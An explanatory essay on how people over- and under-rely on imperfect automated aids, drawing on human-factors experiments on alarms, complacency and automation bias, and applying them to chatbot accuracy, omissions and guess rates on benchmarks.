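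Differences in visibility probably do not fully explain why people respond differently to false alarms and misses. In an experiment with red and green cues, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) gave people feedback after every trial, which revealed both kinds of error equally. False red cues still affected how people treated green ones. When 95% of red cues were right, a green cue made people less inclined to report a target, as it should. When only 75% were right, a green cue had no measurable effect on that inclination, even though green cues were still right 90% of the time. Changing the accuracy of green cues had no such effect on responses to red ones.

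False alarms do not always do more harm overall than misses. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their aircraft-conflict alert, which produced more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots' own sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 at the higher threshold, and their tracking error was about a tenth smaller. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and different pilots took part in the two experiments. About seven in ten alerts were still true at the lower threshold, and they warn that the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger where conflicts are rare and most alerts are false.

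### The 70% estimate

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, estimated how accurate an aid must be to help its users. It took 35 data points from 20 studies, each comparing people who had an aid with people who worked alone. A regression line through these points indicated that people with an aid generally did worse than people without one when the aid was less than about 70% accurate.

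Apart from distracting people, an aid can only worsen their performance if they keep using it. Wickens and Colcombe report that people may continue to depend on an aid after its accuracy drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The drone experiment suggests how much this misuse can harm performance. During busy periods, pilots with no aid detected 92% of system failures, while those with the 60%-accurate aids detected 58% when the aid was prone to misses and 42% when it was prone to false alarms.

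Busy people may accept a worse result on the aided task to protect another task, and Wickens and Dixon's synthesis found signs of this. When they do, a worse result on the aided task alone does not prove misuse. The drone pilots kept up their main task of flying to assigned targets and reporting on them. However, their search for other targets on the ground did not improve to compensate, and their detection rate there also tended to fall.

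The 70% figure describes the average of a group of studies, so it is a poor rule for deciding whether to install a particular aid. Accuracy explained only 41% of the variation in benefit between the studies. Accuracy also combines hits and correct silences in proportions that depend on the base rate. If events occur in 1% of cases, an alarm that never sounds is 99% accurate. The example alarm from the cost calculations is right in 95% of cases, yet an operator should ignore it if a miss is only three times as bad as a needless response. An aid with an accuracy of 60% could still be useful if it never missed an event and people knew this, because they could attend to something else until it sounded.

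### Too little use of a very good aid

People keep depending on poor aids, but experiments suggest that they trust very good aids too little. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 people judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. The dominant colour made up about 52% of each image. People judged some images alone and others after seeing the verdict of an aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). The researchers told them the aid's accuracy and, after every judgement, whether they had answered correctly.

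Averaged over the two colours, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. The aid helped, but they would have reached 93% by copying it without looking at the images. To see how much information they were wasting, Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven possible ways of combining a person's judgement with the aid's. The most efficient way is to average the two sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is

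d′ = √(d′_person² + d′_aid²)

The same rule made four independent gauges twice as sensitive as one. People working alone had a d′ of about 2, so combining their judgments ideally with those of an aid whose d′ was 3 would give √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. The table shows the difference between the sensitivity each strategy predicts and the sensitivity people achieved, pooled across all three experiments.

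| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus achieved d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Average them with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Set the best possible threshold for each of the aid's two verdicts | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the more sensitive judge | +0.29 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
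| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People did only moderately better than if they had settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. Their overall sensitivity was closest to that of probability matching, in which people defer to the aid as often as it is right. But matching did not fit when Bartlett and McCarley examined responses to "orange" and "blue" verdicts separately. More plausibly, people lowered their threshold for answering "orange" when the aid's verdict was "orange" and raised it when the verdict was "blue", but moved it only about half as far as they should have each time, even though the aid's advice should have settled most cases.

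In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could simply have deferred to the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. They seem to have ignored the number, since the aid raised their sensitivity by about as much in those experiments (0.48 and 0.58) as in the one without numbers (0.55). Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

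People also make suboptimal use of automated aids in other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding in security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found that people with an aid performed most like the least efficient strategies. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do, so the problem is not a general inability to combine two opinions.

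Another experiment helps explain how people can depend too much on bad aids and too little on good ones. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to making ideal use of the 60% aid, and fell far short of it with the better ones.

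The formula above shows why. If the aid errs equally often in both directions, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Someone whose own d′ is 2 could raise it only to 2.06 by using such an aid perfectly, so they lose almost nothing by ignoring it. A 96%-accurate aid has a d′ of about 3.5, and perfect use would raise the person's d′ to 4, twice what they would achieve by ignoring it. Giving every aid modest weight therefore does almost no harm when the aid is poor, but forgoes much of the possible improvement when the aid is good. Under time pressure, when people cannot examine the evidence themselves, even modest weight on a poor aid may be too much.

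### Recommendations and visible mistakes

People usually have more time to think about forecasts and other recommendations than about alarms and colour verdicts, which come in long, fast sequences. But seeing a mistake can still have an effect out of proportion to what it reveals about accuracy. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to tie their pay to its forecasts over those of a less accurate person, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

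That result is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence. Seeing an algorithm err should lower the confidence of anyone who had expected perfection, but people who had watched both the algorithm and the person make forecasts knew that the person made larger errors or more of them. The soldier-spotting students made a similar choice when they preferred their own decisions to a better computer's.

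Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. People who made numerical estimates and then received advice moved further towards it if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they believed it came from another person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

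The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of use. Logg and colleagues measured how much people trusted algorithmic advice before seeing it succeed or fail. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm make errors. A person can begin with high trust in an algorithm and lose it quickly. Misuse is then more likely at the start, when trust depends on reputation, and disuse becomes more likely after the first conspicuous mistake.

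Giving people some control over the advice can reduce this kind of disuse. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Such small changes barely affect the algorithm's accuracy, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the increased use.

The reason for an error may matter as well. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, cited by Wickens and Colcombe, found that people trust an aid less when it fails at tasks they find easy. Such a failure can be good evidence of incompetence if the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the aid, but for many machines they are not. In *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, Short (2026) asked participants to decide whether a school should close because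 of expected snow. The automated advice erred in one experiment because snowfall is hard to predict, and in the other because of the algorithm itself. According to the paper's title, error type, reliability and transparency all affected reliance on the advice.

The experiments in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* varied the timing of errors by a collision-warning aid in a simulated farm vehicle. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the aid and the lower they rated its reliability. The differential equation for trust predicts this because it gives recent experience more weight. That weighting is sensible if the aid may be getting worse, but if its accuracy is constant, a late cluster of errors is no stronger evidence of unreliability than an early one.

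### How closely reliance follows accuracy

Accuracy strongly affects reliance when people can see results. Bliss and colleagues' students answered about three times as many alarms when 75% were true as when 25% were, and most of Schuler and Yang's students became more willing to accept verdicts unchecked as they gained experience of a fairly good aid. But their reliance was not always correct. The best response to the alarms was to switch abruptly from ignoring them all to answering them all as accuracy rose, but most students adjusted gradually. In Schuler and Yang's colour task, people made about half of the large shift they needed.

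How much a person relies on an aid does not show whether their trust has poor resolution or is poorly calibrated. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, though it calls resolution "sensitivity". The experiment varied how much people used the aid and how noticeable its errors were, because both affect what people can learn about it. Even a correct estimate of an aid's reliability may not be enough. Bartlett and McCarley told participants how accurate an aid was, and they still underused it, so at least part of the problem lay in how they applied that knowledge when making decisions.

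Misuse and disuse appeared in these results even though the aids gave answers of a word or two and people in many of the experiments learned immediately whether they had been right. So when people over-rely or under-rely on a chatbot, the cause is not necessarily its prose or a lack of ground-truth feedback.

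## Why people stop checking an aid that is usually right

Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave a very accurate aid too little weight, but they had only one task and could look at the evidence for every decision. People doing several tasks at once often make the opposite mistake. They stop looking at what the aid is monitoring, so they miss its failures. Human factors researchers call this complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should because one assumes it is working. How much one should check is disputed, because nobody can watch everything all the time.

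### An automated monitor in a simulated cockpit

In the best-known demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in detail for a group of 24. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, while an automated monitor checked four gauges for faults.

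Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the monitor detected one, a red light came on and the monitor corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. A correct keypress immediately returned the pointer to the centre. Otherwise the program cleared the fault itself when the ten seconds ended, so a participant who was looking elsewhere had little chance of learning that they had missed it.

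For half the participants, the monitor caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups caught similar shares of the monitor's failures. In every later block, people with the variable monitor caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant monitor stayed low. When the researchers switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-monitor group improved but still did not catch up. The 1993 paper reports that the gap appeared about 20 minutes into automated control.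 It also reports that when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the monitor's reliability varied or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks competed for their attention.

The researchers were surprised that people whose monitor missed seven faults in every block did not differ significantly from people whose monitor missed two. Each of these subgroups had about six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, the students who answered alarms in proportion to the alarms' accuracy had adjusted much more clearly. One likely reason is that an alarm draws attention, whereas people using the monitor could learn how often it failed only by looking at the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest instead that a steady routine leads people to form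 an opinion of a device early and stop revising it.

### Errors with and without an aid

That experiment compared kinds of automation, so it could not show how many faults people would have missed with no aid at all. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared performance with and without an aid, using 80 students. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. The students tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

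Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not list the unaided students' score on the six events with wrong directives, so it is calculated from the totals.

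| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent when it should have spoken | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over the whole session, students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong, so the aid did net harm only if an error caused by its failure was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one. This comparison is a little rough, because on the six events where the aid was silent, Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as a sign that the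 student had noticed. Even so, the aided students scored hardly better than the 88 they would have earned by always following the aid.

Students made these errors even though, on average, they underrated the aid, so overtrust does not explain the errors well. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were correct, but students estimated both figures at about 82%. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to obey more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it gave more wrong directives tended to obey fewer of them (−0.44), perhaps because suspicion made them check, or because checking showed them the errors.

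Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

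### Complacency and automation bias as one problem of attention

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people supervising automatic monitors, and automation bias in people taking advice from decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that the two overlap. In both cases, people shift attention away from the raw evidence, such as the gauges. The lack of checking does no harm and stays hidden until the aid fails, when it results in an error of omission or commission.

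Their model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to check too little. This readiness depends on the person, including their attitude to technology, and on the aid, including how reliable and consistent it is. Whether it leads to less checking depends on the circumstances, above all workload. Attention here includes taking in what one sees and giving it weight. Someone may look at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking in the reading, or may take it in and discount it.

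The model also contains a feedback loop. Each time someone skips a check and sees no harm from it, they have saved effort and become more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes them more likely to check, but the less they check, the fewer failures they notice. The same loop can operate without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency* recounts a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. A work team had walked back along an open line once that day without incident, and assumed that doing it again after lunch would be safe.

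Workload may also affect what people learn from the outcomes they do see. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) presents evidence that mental load affects some of the ways people update their trust in an AI aid from trial to trial, but not others. A busy person might therefore check less and also draw different lessons from the successes and failures they notice.

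Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both effects occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove them. They are also pessimistic about instructions. Skitka's second experiment gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, six opportunities for each kind of error. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" displayed beside every directive reduced either kind. Students told that they must verify directives obeyed an average of 3.31 wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among students told only that they could. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced the average to 2.59.

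Nothing the researchers tried reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85. Limited attention could explain the difference, because catching an omission requires people to keep checking unprompted throughout the session while doing everything else.

Experiencing an aid's failures may be better than warnings at getting people to keep checking it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants encounter rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

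### When not checking is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to blaming operators for complacency. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they argue that calling behaviour complacent faults a person for missing signals when the system's design may be responsible. They also argue that someone with several things to watch should check each only as often as its failures justify, and that a person who does this perfectly will still miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher must therefore show that people checked less than the optimal amount. Checking more than that, which Moray calls scepticism, is also a mistake. It wastes time that a reliable aid could have saved, so it is a form of disuse.

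For an aid that gives one recommendation at a time, the optimum is easy to calculate. Let e be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Checking is worthwhile when

e × L > c

Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a wrong answer causes 30 minutes of extra work, and a check takes one minute. Over 1,000 recommendations, checking every one takes 1,000 minutes. Checking none lets through 20 errors, which cause 600 minutes of extra work, so the person is better off not checking at all. An experimenter who looked only at the aid's failures would find that this person had followed all of its wrong advice.

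If each wrong answer wastes two hours instead, the 20 errors waste 2,400 minutes and the person should check everything. If the aid then improves until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the loss falls back to 600 minutes, and checking everything again takes more time than it saves. A person can therefore be right to stop checking as an aid's record improves. If a check catches only some errors, the loss per error, L, has to be multiplied by the share it catches, which makes checking even less worthwhile. The same rule applies to a chatbot's answer, though checking one may take much longer than glancing at a gauge.

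In the cockpit simulation, faults that the monitor missed lasted ten seconds. An operator who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of them, however alert they were at each glance. With the 87.5% monitor, two such faults occurred in each 600-second block, so a glance had about a 3% chance (20/600) of finding one. Glancing was worthwhile only if missing a fault was at least 30 times as bad as taking a glance. With the 56% monitor, the chance was about 12%, and missing a fault needed to be only about nine times as bad. The researchers did not tell participants how bad a miss was, and asked them to focus on the other tasks. A low detection rate therefore does not by itself prove that anyone was complacent.

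The differences between groups are harder to defend as optimal. The 56% monitor missed seven faults per block and the variable one an average of 4.5, so people with the 56% monitor had more reason to look at the gauges. Yet the variable group caught more failures than the constant-reliability group, whose two halves performed alike. The constant-reliability group also did no better on the joystick and fuel tasks, so they do not appear to have gained anything from checking less. In Skitka's study, students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the work just as hard. Any effort they saved by not checking did not show up in the researchers' measurements.

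Skitka's experiment also makes a purely rational explanation doubtful. About one directive in 16 was wrong, so checking was worthwhile unless the effort of looking at the relevant gauge or the map was more than a sixteenth as bad as an error. The effort was probably not that great for students who had nothing to do but watch one screen. The evidence from the airline pilots is stronger, because they failed to meet a standard they themselves endorsed.

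A better test of complacency records what people look at as well as what they miss. Bahner and colleagues compared the information that participants consulted before accepting a diagnosis with the information they needed to verify it. Participants verified too little by this measure, and those who followed wrong advice tended to have checked least. But Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that complete verification is the right standard only if errors are serious enough to justify the effort. People may also be unable to sustain it over long periods. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for human beings. If they are right, a system that is safe only when its operator never looks away is badly designed, even if the operator who looks away has made a mistake.

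### How much the automation does

The harm from an unnoticed failure also depends on how much of the work the aid has taken over, which researchers call the degree of automation. It rises as an aid moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as the person has less say at each stage. A ship's radar that highlights other vessels has a low degree of automation, while the Royal Majesty's autopilot had a high one.

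In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the aid worked, but it also reduced people's awareness of what the system was doing and made performance worse when the aid failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a rank correlation scale from −1 to +1, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over by hand.

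The trade-off was steepest where studies compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose an action. In those studies the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though few of them measured that performance. On the attentional account, this may be because a person who still has to choose what to do must examine the situation, while a person who only approves a choice can do so without looking. A chatbot can be either kind of aid, depending on whether its user asks for the relevant facts or for a decision.

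Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested these predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Crews tested a pressure-relief system manually or with one of three degrees of computerised help. Jamieson and Skraaning found no support for the lumberjack effect and concluded that it was of little use to designers of complex systems. In a separate reply to a critic, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that researchers can use general models to predict performance in them.

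Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the effect properly. A valve in the plant failed while the computerised aid kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews per condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. These objections weaken the negative result but do not show that the effect holds among experts. In the meta-analysis, 14 of the 18 studies used students, and only three used people with professional experience of the task.

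## What changes when advice is written in free-form language

A user who knows an alarm's hit rate, its false-alarm rate, the base rate and how serious each kind of error is can work out when to follow it. This information is enough because an alarm is simpler than a chatbot in several ways.

| The alarm model assumes | For an alarm | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of states | It sounds or stays silent | An answer can be any text, often with many claims |
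| One kind of event, with a base rate | A fault occurs in, say, 1% of cases | Users ask about anything, so there is no one event to count |
| A single threshold | One setting decides when it sounds | The system may answer or decline, and may include or leave out each claim |
| Two kinds of error | False alarms and misses | False claims, omissions, imprecise answers and answers to a different question |
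| A reliability figure that carries over to the next use | The same detector faces the same kind of case | Accuracy depends on the topic, the wording and the version |

Free-form language explains only some of these differences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of measuring reliance on chatbots partly to their complex text, but also to their general-purpose nature and their use over many turns. A general-purpose aid that could say only yes or no would still lack a single base rate and still be better on some topics than others. But each of its answers would be either right or wrong, while a chatbot's answers are often not simply one or the other.

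### Answers that are partly right

Suppose an answer makes n claims, each with probability q of being right, and the errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is qⁿ. With 20 claims at 98% each, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A longer answer that makes more claims is therefore less likely to be free of errors, even if each claim is just as reliable.

| Each claim is right | All of 5 claims right | All of 20 | All of 50 |
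|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

About 27% of the 20-claim answers in the example contain exactly one false claim, and only 6% contain more. A user who rejects a whole faulty answer will therefore usually lose 19 true claims to avoid one false one, while following all of it means acting on its errors. People can avoid both outcomes by using some parts of an answer and ignoring others.

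Relying on only some parts of an answer can greatly improve the result. Suppose 18 of the 20 claims are always right and the other two are figures that are each right 80% of the time, which again averages 98%. Acting on a true claim gains one unit and acting on a false one loses 60. Following the whole answer then loses 4.4 units on average, and rejecting it gains nothing. Using the 18 reliable claims and ignoring the figures gains 18 units. The bottle inspector faced the same problem, but the inspector's aid gave separate verdicts on cracks and labels, whereas here the reader has to work out where one kind of claim ends and another begins.

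Errors in real answers are rarely independent. If a chatbot misinterprets the question, most of the claims in its answer may be wrong. When each answer contains 20 claims and 98% of all claims are right, the share of answers that are entirely right can range from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no answer has more than one false claim, and 98% if the false claims are all in answers that are entirely wrong. Users therefore cannot work out from the accuracy of individual claims alone how many answers they can follow without changes.

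A test called GDP.pdf shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. It asks models questions about 100 long professional documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for judging the answers, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion only 33.2% of the time. If each task had 13 criteria and failures were independent, a model with that result would meet about 92% of the individual criteria. It would meet fewer if failures clustered within tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* provides for both scores, the share of answers that meet every criterion and the average share of criteria met.

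Which score matters depends on what the user wants to do. Someone following instructions to rewire a lamp needs every step to be right. Someone who asks for ten restaurants needs only one good one, and loses little if another has closed. Two people can therefore be right to treat the same answer differently, even if both judge its accuracy correctly.

### Omissions from an aid that is never silent

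An operator who knows an alarm's negative predictive value can decide whether to rely on its silence. A chatbot asked for advice almost always produces some text, so its answer may look complete even when it omits something.

Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back. The reply covers doses, timing and taking the tablets with food, but does not mention that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicines. The reader cannot tell whether the warning is missing because there is no danger, because the reply was kept short, or because nothing in the request prompted it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other person leaves unsaid. This is reasonable with a pharmacist who knows the customer and would probably have mentioned any danger they had seen. Someone who draws the same conclusion from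 a chatbot's reply may take the missing warning as a sign that ibuprofen is safe for them.

Nobody can calculate a negative predictive value for omissions in the ordinary way, because the formula needs a count of correct omissions and every answer correctly leaves out an unlimited number of irrelevant things. Researchers get round this by deciding beforehand what a good answer must contain. GDP.pdf, for example, uses criteria written by experts. An ordinary user has no such list. A user could ask directly whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure tablets and get a yes or a no, which is much closer to an alarm's output, but people ask that only if they already suspect a problem.

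Omissions can also become more common without any visible sign. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a test of questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who switched to the newer model would have noticed the omissions only if they already knew the missing facts. Skitka's students missed many of the events their aid failed to announce, but they had gauges they could check.

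### Accuracy that depends on the question

An alarm's sensitivity usually stays much the same from one use to the next. With chatbots, even the ranking of models depends on the subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, and three different companies each had the top model in at least one field.

Changing the questions within the same fields can matter as much. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that when Google's new model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, and otherwise declined or was partly right. A month later, after Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions, corrected others and added new ones, the figure was 4%. For GPT-6 Astra, it went from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across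 the two sets. A user whose questions resemble neither set has even less reason to expect either figure to apply.

The wording of a request affects a language model's answer because the model generates it from a probability distribution that depends on the request's text. Wording also determines which answers are correct. While preparing their test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues had to replace a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, because several cases do. The new version specified a Privy Council case from 2020. People who type questions into a chatbot rarely revise them this way, so they may get a correct answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

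Even identical wording can produce different answers, because the system generates each one by random sampling. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) included a short puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Of ten answers from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, two correctly began with Clarissa and eight began with Keira, who is the eldest in her family. Some of the eight then contradicted themselves. The study used a setting that makes variation easy to see, and newer models would probably solve the puzzle. But the most common answer was wrong, which shows why repeating a question is a weak check.

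Swoopes and colleagues showed nineteen students and recent students one answer to a question of this kind and also sets of ten. They found no statistically significant effect on ratings of trust, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, some participants took agreement between answers as a sign of reliability. One thought the differences showed how much the system knew, even if some of the facts were false.

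Because a chatbot's accuracy is so uneven, trust based on its average accuracy is a poor guide to when to rely on it. A user who correctly believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time overall has calibrated trust in one sense, but will rely on it too much for obscure court cases and too little for common facts. The user needs functional specificity, meaning separate expectations for each kind of question. This is harder than it was for the operators in Lee and See's process plants, because their controllers were distinct pieces of equipment, while a chatbot answers every kind of request in the same window and usually in the same style. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to predict a model's performance in one area from its successes and failures in another.

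Users would take a long time to form specific expectations of a chatbot, even if they always found out whether its answers were right. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time on some topic, an estimate based on 25 answers will typically be off by about six percentage points. The AA-Omniscience test covers 42 topics, so reaching even that precision on all of them would take 1,050 answers that the user knew to be right or wrong. By then the system may have changed. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and it had released GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November. A yes-or-no aid that covered the same topics and changed as often would be just as hard to learn, so this difficulty is not due to free-form language.

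### Guessing or declining to answer

One part of the alarm model applies to chatbots almost unchanged. The level of confidence at which a chatbot gives an answer instead of replying "I don't know" works like an alarm's threshold. Lowering it produces more right answers and more wrong ones.

The AA-Omniscience test measures where models set it. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The models cannot search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Asked for the energy content of a ton of coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units, a model that answers "25" is partly correct. The guess rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is

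incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it resembles an alarm's false-alarm rate, which also excludes hits.

Guess rates differ widely between models, even though every model receives the same instruction. In late October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

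Users need to know how often a model is right when it offers an answer. The table shows this for three models. A guess rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The figures for the two Gemini models come directly from the published scores. Those for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from its guess rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong.

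| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Like a positive predictive value, the last column depends on a kind of base rate, which here is the share of a user's questions that the model can answer. The questions here were hard enough that only experts would be expected to know the answers. On everyday questions, nearly all the answers from any of the three would be right, so the difference between them would shrink.

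The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose declining is neutral and a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Opus 5.5 is the most useful when k is below about 0.6, Gemini 4 Carbon when k is between about 0.6 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon when k is above about 4. Someone trying to remember a film's name might prefer a model that guesses freely, and someone looking up a drug dose might prefer one that often declines. As with alarms, the threshold should be higher when this kind of error does more harm.

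The models also differ in how much they know, so these results do not isolate the threshold. A low guess rate does not require much knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which used the older questions, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate, at 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly. A system that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues point out that it would also have had a net score of zero, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Its users would get no wrong answers but also no help, much like people who disuse a good aid.

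Some wrong answers in the test come from false information the model has learned, not from guessing. If the model assigns such an answer a high probability, no reasonable threshold will filter it out. Web search, which the test excludes, might correct some of these errors and introduce others from unreliable pages.

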